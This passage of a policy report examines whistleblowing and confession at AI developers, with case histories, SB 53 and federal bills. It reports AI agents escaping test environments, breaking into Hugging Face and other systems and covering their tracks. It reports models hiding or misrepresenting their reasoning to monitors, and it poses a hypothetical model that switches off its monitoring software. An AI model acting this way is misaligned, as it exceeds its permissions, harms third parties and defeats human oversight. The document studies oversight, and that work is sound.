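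Training and simpler forms would help the nurse who is unsure whether a near miss counts as reportable, but they would do little for the technician, who knows what he did and whom he could tell. He might care more about visible action, if he believed his managers would check the valve straight away and look at why he was behind schedule. If he expected them only to retrain him, he would be risking his career for very little improvement in safety.

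Employers can get more reports without relaxing their safety rules. In a study by Probst and Estrada that the National Academies describe, employees whose supervisors enforced safety policies had far fewer accidents and said they reported all of them. Where enforcement was lax or the safety climate poor, employees left more than three accidents unreported for every one they reported. The employees supplied these counts themselves, and people who resent their employer may remember more unreported accidents. But employees may also find it easier to tell a supervisor about a breach if that supervisor enforces the rules every day than if they ignore them until something goes wrong.

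## Case histories of whistleblowers, including those at AI developers

Hospital and railway reporting schemes deal mostly with small events, and the people who use them seldom become known outside their workplace. People who take a serious matter to a regulator or a newspaper often become publicly known, and journalists then record what they knew, whom they told and what they lost as a result. Readers can learn from these case histories how a disclosure came about, step by step, but not how many people in the same position said nothing.

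### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is meant to help governments design an office to receive reports about AI companies. Beri and Baker found little public data on why people blow the whistle, so they drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

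Beri typically spent one and a half to three hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and what followed. He marked a field as unclear when he could not settle it from the sources, so many of the results are ranges. For example, fear of retaliation weighed on 13 of the 30 people, did not weigh on 5, and was unclear for 12, so the true share is between 43 and 83 per cent.

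| Feature | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Feared retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| First told somebody inside the organisation | 50% |
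| Last told somebody outside it | At least 83% |
| Took part in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |

Of the 30 whistleblowers, at least 77 per cent first spoke up while they still worked for the organisation, and at least two-thirds did so within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Many reported it outside the organisation only after telling somebody inside, as George Galatis did at the Millstone nuclear plant. Retaliation included unjust dismissal for at least a fifth of the whistleblowers and death threats against four, including Arnold Gundersen, who had reported a nuclear services company.

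The figure for moral motives is less informative than it looks, because Beri coded 26 people as morally motivated, 4 as unclear and none as lacking a moral motive. The measure therefore can't distinguish one whistleblower from another. He tried to allow for people's tendency to describe themselves flatteringly by comparing several accounts of each case and considering what colleagues who kept quiet had stood to gain. But he built the dataset himself, and a second coder might have read some motives differently.

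The sample can't show whether rewards work, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker still recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the penalty, perhaps more than the 10 to 30 per cent that US financial regulators pay. They base this on economic models, laboratory experiments and the record of the SEC's programme.

Famous cases seem to under-represent anonymous whistleblowers. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people, most of whom will never appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. Famous cases may also overstate how often whistleblowers face retaliation, since a dismissal or a death threat makes a better news story than a problem that a company quietly fixed after a complaint.

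A more serious limit is that everyone in the sample spoke up. Suppose 100 employees know about a fraud and 10 report it, 6 of whom fear retaliation. If 54 of the 90 who stay silent are also afraid, frightened employees and the others report the fraud at the same rate, 10 per cent. If 81 of the 90 are afraid, only 7 per cent of the frightened employees report it, compared with 31 per cent of the others. The ten whistleblowers are the same in both cases, so studying them alone can't show whether fear deters reporting. Beri and Baker collected what they could about silent colleagues but judged it too sparse and imprecise to publish.

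The six to ten people who had taken part in the wrongdoing most closely resemble the technician who signed for an unchecked valve. The published counts combine their motives with everyone else's and do not show whether prosecutors treated them leniently. Most of them could probably also accuse someone else, because the wrongdoing in the sample was usually an organisation's continuing practice. Unlike the technician, who can only confess, a person who exposes a scheme run by his superiors is both confessing and reporting others.

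### OpenAI's exit agreements

The first widely known dispute of this kind at OpenAI was about whether former employees could criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. The following month, the news site Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

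After the report appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign exposed the agreement, but nobody knows how many people had already signed it and kept quiet.

The terms in effect rewarded silence, and the reward was large compared with most rewards for speaking. An employee who lost $2 million in vested equity would need a 30 per cent share of a $6.7 million penalty to make up for it. That is far more than the total penalties the US nuclear regulator proposed in 2025.

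In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Five former OpenAI researchers signed it, and several current employees signed anonymously because they feared reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). The signatories asked companies to stop using broad confidentiality agreements against whistleblowers and complained that companies had only weak obligations to share safety information with governments. OpenAI replied that staff could already raise concerns in several ways, including through an anonymous hotline, according to TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*.

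CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a research centre at Northwestern University, called the letter disappointing because it discussed non-disclosure agreements instead of hazards such as misinformation or loss of control over AI systems. But people bound by a confidentiality agreement can object to it more safely than they can describe what it covers. Even so, readers of the letter had no way to judge how serious the hidden problems were.

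Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a familiar pattern in which a technology company sets up a safety team, loses interest and cuts the team's funding, and idealistic members then speak out. It compared the letter with the case of Frances Haugen at Meta. Haugen, however, had copied thousands of pages of internal documents, so journalists and regulators could check much of what she told them.

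Two later disclosures in 2024 were more specific than the letter. In July the Washington Post reported that unnamed whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. A regulator could check this by reading the contracts. In September William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems.

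Former staff have also campaigned on matters that were already public. Fortune reported that nine former OpenAI employees were among more than 30 people who signed a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control. The former employees' experience gave the letter weight.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from its closed test environment and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion publicly, on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI says the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and that it traced the attack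 to its agents on 20 July.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. It blamed a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so the public may have learned of the earliest intrusion more than three months after it happened.

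| Where the agents or models went | Who first made it public | Who added detail later |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | The victim | OpenAI, then outside evaluators |
| A client of the technology firm Modal (OpenAI) | The press | – |
| Three companies (Anthropic) | Anthropic | – |
| US government websites (OpenAI) | OpenAI | A cybersecurity firm |

The entry for the government websites relies on the Associated Press, which reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed its agents' probing of them. On 1 October the firm Asymmetric Security said the agents had covered their tracks after gaining unauthorised access, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI has also been reviewing what its agents did in earlier months and notifying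 the organisations affected. An organisation that had not noticed an intrusion therefore depended on OpenAI to find it and notify them.

No employee publicly broke the news of any of these four incidents. Staff may have spoken to the reporters who wrote about them, but outsiders can't tell. Employees did contribute with the company's permission. OpenAI let a researcher from another safety organisation and staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, work in its offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. METR's report in August gave the public a much fuller account of the attack.

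The companies' disclosures resemble confessions and fit the economic models fairly well. OpenAI admitted that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation, but only after Hugging Face had found the intrusion and was investigating it. Anthropic came forward nine days after OpenAI, when journalists and lawmakers were already asking about such incidents. Japan's power companies had likewise disclosed old reactor accidents soon after one of them made the first disclosure. In each case staying silent had just become riskier, although Anthropic may have wanted to disclose anyway.

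### Warnings from people still employed

In 2024 some current employees were too frightened to sign the open letter by name. In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing the automation of AI development, Lau and colleagues reported.

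In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, later counted 1,386 signatures on the petition and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of everyone working at frontier developers. If she was right, the companies could hardly have punished everyone who signed. But the petition was safer to sign than the 2024 letter, because it asked the government for something and accused nobody of misconduct. The larger number of signatures is therefore poor evidence that staff had become less afraid of their employers.

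Several researchers had also resigned publicly. In February 2026, safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week, warning of risks, according to Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026). Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September attracted by far the most attention. Coxon, 27, had worked at the two companies for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

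Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, because employees had to stay for six before any of it vested (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He argued that he therefore had nothing to gain by talking up Anthropic's value. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company too. The sacrifice is some evidence that he was sincere, although it doesn't make his predictions more accurate.

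He did not accuse either company of breaking a rule. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but feared that competitive pressure would lead it to cut corners later. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that he called the companies' safety work inadequate, not fake. Most of the new information he offered was about what colleagues said in private. He told WIRED that people at Anthropic talked of "endgame" and "crunch time", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

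The next day Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people). This was an unusually frank admission about work he led, though he was not admitting to an error or misconduct.

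Hubinger's job was probably safer than this suggests. Wiblin noted in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. An employee who repeats his employer's published opinion more bluntly takes a much smaller risk than one who reveals something the employer wants to hide.

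Lawmakers of both parties called for new rules that week, including some who seldom took part in debates about AI, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Within days, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down. But Coxon spoke less than two months after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, and several lawmakers who wrote to OpenAI asked about its agents. The warning might have had much less effect a year earlier, before anyone could point to an attack.

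### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees also spoke openly that September. Mikita Balesni gave the same odds of extinction as Hubinger. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed them both, along with Jasmine Wang.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers called a pretext. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, but he wrote that a manager told him, without putting it in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He believed he was really fired for spending months warning colleagues that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how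 its AI agents reason. Balesni said he was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations.

*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, in The Free Press Journal, relays Wall Street Journal reports of a leak inquiry at OpenAI. A September article had described the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model, as making the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing design details to an outside safety researcher, partly in self-deleting messages. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

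In an open letter to the company's safety leadership on 8 October, the three denied being the source of the article. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* adds that Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. The company replied the next day that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but did not say what it was.

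The public evidence doesn't settle who was right. Wiblin thought the reasons were probably pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though OpenAI dismissed all three at the same hour. But the leak inquiry had a plausible independent origin, and the company could hardly describe a leaked secret in public without repeating it. Many OpenAI employees had also signed the July petition, so public concern about safety can't by itself explain why the company chose these three. A better test would be how OpenAI treats employees who discuss their work with outsiders just as freely but never criticise the company.

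In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said he had written an internal memo about security and refused to sign a letter demanding that the board resign. thezvi warned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, although OpenAI had not responded to it after more than a week.

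The dismissals could make colleagues more cautious, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, but an employee deciding whether to speak cannot check this. He knows that three people who criticised the company lost their jobs, and that the company won't say exactly why. The US nuclear regulator would call this a possible chilling effect and might interview the staff, as it did at St. Lucie.

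### Sworn witnesses and unnamed sources

On 5 October, four days after the dismissals, Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified at a New York City Council hearing on the dangers of AI. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", according to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*.

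Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), Menin said that all except Meta had agreed to appear only after the Council threatened a subpoena. Musk's company SpaceXAI did not attend.

Questioning witnesses under oath produced little new information. When Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk of catastrophe, OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, said she didn't know and that even 1 per cent would be unacceptable. Asked about the three dismissals, she said she had not been involved but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Both answers may have been honest. The companies had mostly sent policy staff, whereas TEPCO had uncovered its old cases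 by questioning technical staff.

The New York City Council was also considering a law that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The law would not reward someone like Coxon, who reported no violation that the city could fine.

Dwyer had also told the Council that OpenAI should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people could control it. On 24 November, more than two dozen unnamed sources said in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) that the companies' unreleased models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. They also said that some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version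 of it for the people monitoring them.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe.

This disclosure was more useful than another estimate of the odds of extinction, because evaluators with access to the models could check it. But readers had to trust Mills's judgement of her sources, some of whom did not work for the companies. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. To do that, the employees would have to give up the anonymity that may have let them speak.

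Employees had posted under their own names in September, but later critics were anonymous. The October dismissals may explain this, as may the change of subject. Staff can usually give an opinion about the future of AI without breaching a contract, but a description of an unreleased model's behaviour is likely to be confidential at any company.

### Opinions, reports and confessions

The table sets the main disclosures by people at AI developers side by side.

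| Date | Who spoke | About what | To whom | What they risked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2024 | A departing researcher | OpenAI's exit agreement | The press | Vested equity |
| June 2024 | Former staff by name, some current staff anonymously | Secrecy and weak oversight | The public | Jobs, for current staff |
| July 2024 | Unnamed whistleblowers | Terms of OpenAI's agreements | The SEC | Unknown |
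| September 2024 | A former researcher | Poor security | The Senate | Standing in the industry |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 staff and executives | The need to be able to slow down | The US government | Little, because so many signed |
| September 2026 | A researcher as he resigned | The race and its dangers | The public | Equity about to vest |
| September 2026 | Serving researchers | The same dangers | The public | Jobs |
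| October 2026 | Three dismissed researchers | Their dismissal and outside scrutiny | OpenAI's safety leadership and the public | They had already lost their jobs |
| October 2026 | Former staff | The same dangers | New York City Council | Standing in the industry |
| November 2026 | More than two dozen unnamed sources | Unreleased models | The press | Jobs, for current staff |

Most of these people had left, were leaving, or spoke as part of a group. The clearest exceptions are the researchers who posted under their own names in September 2026, and OpenAI dismissed three of them within weeks. Most people in Beri and Baker's sample, by contrast, first spoke while still employed. The real difference may be smaller, because Beri and Baker also counted reports made inside the organisation. Korbak had raised his concerns at OpenAI for months before the public heard about them, and others may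 have done the same without success.

Only four of the ten disclosures contained much that an outsider could check: the exit agreement, the complaint about such agreements, the Senate testimony on security and the account of the unreleased models. The other six were mainly opinions about risk or a company's behaviour. An opinion can still matter, as the reaction to Coxon showed, but an inspector can't tell from it where to look.

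Companies also seem to respond to specific disclosures with specific changes or promises. OpenAI dropped its exit terms within days of the Vox report. In autumn 2026, a leak revealed the text of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately, and critics objected that it would prevent states from regulating AI developers. Wiblin reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite that part, though he thought the promised changes fell well short of what was needed. In both cases the company could fix the immediate complaint by editing a document, which is much easier than slowing down AI research.

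None of the ten was a confession of the speaker's own misconduct. Coxon came closest in one sense, because he had helped build the systems he warned about and said he left because he could no longer take part. Whether this makes him complicit depends on whether the race is considered wrongdoing. No one has identified a rule that he broke.

The absence of public confessions is only weak evidence that people at AI developers don't confess. An engineer who misconfigures a test would normally tell a manager, and the public would never hear of it. Journalists are also more interested in warnings about human extinction than in an engineer's admission of a mistake. Even in Beri and Baker's sample, most of the whistleblowers had no part in the wrongdoing.

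In the 2026 incidents, somebody at OpenAI chose to run the evaluation without its safeguards, and somebody at Anthropic or its testing partner misunderstood how the test environment was connected. Either person may have promptly reported this internally. Both companies explained the failures in the company's name, which protects the individuals but also prevents colleagues from seeing how the company treats someone who admits a mistake.

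In their open letter, the three dismissed researchers said that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and told an executive about it. This is the only personal admission on record, and it is minor. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it played a part in her dismissal. In its reply, the company promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. A colleague deciding whether to report a similar mistake has to weigh that promise against Wang's dismissal, without knowing the reason for it.

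## Laws and company rules for disclosure at AI developers

California law has protected some disclosures by staff at AI developers since 1 January 2026, so they do not have to rely entirely on their employers' promises. Congress is considering several bills that would protect such disclosures nationally. Legislators wrote nearly all of these laws and bills for people who report their employer, so they may give less protection to someone who wants to confess their own misconduct.

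Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer tests whether a new model will try to switch off the software that monitors it. The company has publicly committed to running this test before every release. The model fails 2 of the 20 runs. The engineer is behind schedule and suspects a fault in the test, so she records only the 18 passes, although she knows she should record all 20. The company releases the model and states in a published summary that the model passed. A month later she discovers that the test was working properly, and she wants to tell someone.

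### Whom California protects

California's law, SB 53, applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

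The strongest protection goes to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths after a developer loses control of a model and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Other employees rely mainly on California's older whistleblower law.

| | Covered employees | Other employees |
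|---|---|---|
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of any law, including SB 53 |
| To whom inside the company | A person with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | A person with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem |
| To whom outside it | The state attorney general or a federal authority | A government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an inquiry |
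| Anonymous internal channel | Guaranteed at companies above the revenue threshold | Unclear |

In both cases the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports, so she is protected even if she is wrong, provided she had sensible grounds. The anonymous channel requires only that a covered employee believe in good faith what she reports. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that an employee with an honest hunch may therefore use the channel but have no claim if the company identifies and punishes her.

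The company must update the anonymous reporter every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses. Many hospital staff stop reporting because they never hear what happened, so the monthly update could matter as much as the anonymity. But the law does not stop a company from trying to identify the reporter, and LawAI expects that companies could often succeed. The engineer ran the test alone, so her manager would know at once who had sent the report.

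An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and ask the court for an order that temporarily reverses the company's decision. The court must consider whether her treatment would frighten her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. The law also bars developers from using contracts or policies to stop covered employees from making these disclosures, which would rule out some of the secrecy terms that OpenAI once put in its exit agreements.

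### Criticism of the law and the case for it

The law does not cover contractors, although AI developers often use them to attack models to find weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. An earlier version of the bill covered them. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described protections for "employees and contractors of large developers", but by September the committee mentioned only employees. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

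It is also unclear which employees are covered. LawAI notes that a court could include anyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can lead to a critical safety incident. A narrower reading would protect only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. An engineer who builds the test software might not know whether she was covered until a judge decided.

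The 50-casualty threshold causes a similar problem. Nobody can predict with much confidence how many people a model might harm, and a danger to 49 people would not qualify. LawAI also notes that a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out falls outside the definition, however large.

Even lawyers' guides may overstate the protection that SB 53 gives. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who notices that an AI system running a regional power grid could overload transformers and cause more than $1 billion in damage. CEB says the law would protect her if she reported this internally. But she might have trouble proving that SB 53 covered her report, because a model that makes bad decisions while its operators are still in control has not obviously evaded control, committed a crime or helped anyone build a weapon.

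The penalties are also small. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is 0.002 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that the law classes as large. Fines for other breaches of SB 53 can reach $1 million each. The employee could cost the company more by suing, but she must be willing to do so.

Arguments for the law rest mostly on what it requires companies to publish. LawAI thinks the law's main achievement is to increase the number of safety problems that employees can report. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework usually broke no law, so an employee who told the authorities had little protection. Now a developer breaks the law if it ignores its framework or misleads the public about it, and any employee can report this to the government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the law as a way to gather evidence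 about risks that are changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies decide how to manage the risks, and the state checks their claims. Insiders are among the few people who can tell the state when a claim is false.

There is no public evidence yet on how many people have used these protections. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about employees' disclosures. A low number of disclosures would be hard to interpret, as it was at nuclear plants.

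### What SB 53 would do for the engineer

The engineer is probably a covered employee, because she tests models for dangerous behaviour. She would have trouble showing that two failed runs amounted to a danger of mass casualties. She could more easily report a breach of the law. The company's published summary was false, but SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and her managers believed her figures. That exception does not cover the company's failure to follow its framework, which required a proper test. She can therefore report that failure, although she caused it.

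The law then protects her from punishment for telling. It does not promise her anything for having hidden the result. If the company dismisses her and she sues, the case has two steps:

1. She has to show that her disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal.
2. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her "for legitimate, independent reasons" even if she had not made the disclosure.

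The second step is usually easy to apply. If an auditor had already found the two missing runs, for example, the company could say it would have dismissed her anyway. But here the company learned about them only from her. She could argue that it can't meet the test, because she would still have her job if she had kept quiet. The company could reply that it dismissed her for hiding the result and would do the same to anyone it caught. The wording of the law allows both arguments, and a careful lawyer could not tell her in advance which would win.

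A court might also be reluctant to stop the dismissal while the case continued. A temporary order under SB 53 cannot prevent a company from disciplining an employee for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". The engineer could argue that her misconduct was related because it was the subject of her disclosure, but a company would argue that falsifying a test was unrelated to retaliation.

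She is still better placed than the nuclear technician in one respect, because SB 53 does not exclude workers who deliberately cause a violation on their own initiative. SB 53 also penalises companies rather than individual workers. California has no AI regulator that could fine her or ban her from the industry, though a prosecutor might investigate her if her false result had helped to deceive investors or customers.

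The engineer's main risk is therefore losing her job and any equity that depends on it, so an amnesty from the state would add almost nothing to her incentive to confess. Her decision is simpler than the technician's. If dismissal is all she fears, she compares the chance of being dismissed after confessing with the chance that the company finds the missing runs and dismisses her then. If she puts the second chance at 5 per cent, a promise to protect her job would have to be at least 95 per cent reliable for confessing to be no riskier than staying silent.

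The company has little financial reason to make such a promise. SB 53 bases the fine on the severity of the breach and has no equivalent of the nuclear regulator's credit for companies that find and correct their own violations. The attorney general could be lenient with a company that came forward, but a manager could not count on it.

The state would probably never learn of the two failed runs without a confession. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. But deception by a model does not count as a critical safety incident if it happened during a test designed to provoke it.

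### Bills before Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would do more for insiders than any other bill. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither the Act nor the amendment passes before the present Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

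The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect employees, contractors and former staff. They could report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or a manager. An employee who won a retaliation case would get her job back and double her lost pay, and no contract could take these rights away.

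LawAI considers the protection for reports of danger the bill's most important feature, because many of the most serious AI risks involve no violation of law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) think it is unclear, for example, whether present law would have protected an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment and warned the government before the model reached Hugging Face.

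They also identify three gaps. First, the bill lets a whistleblower defeat a secrecy agreement in court, but it does not punish a company for asking staff to sign one. Employees who don't know that an agreement is unenforceable will still keep quiet. By contrast, the SEC has a rule against imposing such agreements, and one company paid an $18 million penalty for breaking it. Second, outside researchers who test models without pay have no protection, and a developer can cut off their access. Third, the bill does not mention equity. Staff at private companies often can't sell their shares except in sales that the company arranges, so an employer could punish someone severely by excluding her from those sales, without dismissing her. The bill bans discrimination "in any other manner", which might cover this, but an employee could wait years for a court to confirm it.

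Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for stronger protection. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would extend the bill to anyone with access to a system under a written agreement and add fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $200 million, compared with California's $10,000.

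The bill would leave the engineer about as uncertain of her protection as SB 53 does. It protects a "lawful act" of providing information, which would include her confession but not her decision to hide the result. Its burdens of proof come from the law that protects airline whistleblowers. That law also excludes employees who deliberately break safety rules without their employer's direction, but the bill leaves that exclusion out. A court would still have to decide whether the company had dismissed her for the confession or for the conduct she confessed to.

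Other federal proposals concentrate on what companies must report.

| Proposal | Position at the start of December 2026 | Protection for whistleblowers | Incident reports by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending since May 2025 | Yes | No |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, published in June 2026 | Yes | Within 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, now under revision | None as introduced | Within 72 hours |
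| Anthropic's draft bill | Shared privately with members of Congress | Yes | For major incidents |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, published in November 2026 | Not mentioned in the announcement | Yes |

Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that the Great American AI Act combined whistleblower protection with incident reporting and independent audits. The act would also have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Two of the act's sponsors then turned the part about frontier developers into the FRONTIER Act and dropped the whistleblower protections. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, calls the omission odd. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel open to the public, so an employee could report an incident to the government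 but would have no new protection if her employer found out.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident is broader than that of California's SB 53, which counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act would count one even if it did no harm, so the Canary Institute's commentator thinks a developer would have to report any model that broke out of its test environment. This would reveal far more incidents like those of July 2026, but probably not the engineer's two failed runs, because this bill also excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

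The bill as introduced would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including parts of SB 53. California's ban on retaliation might survive, but it would protect fewer disclosures, because much of what employees can now report is a breach of the transparency rules that the bill would override. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan has been rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which may help her version.

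Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would require companies to protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would also require incident reports, and it would let states adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act's sponsors are still asking for comments on the text.

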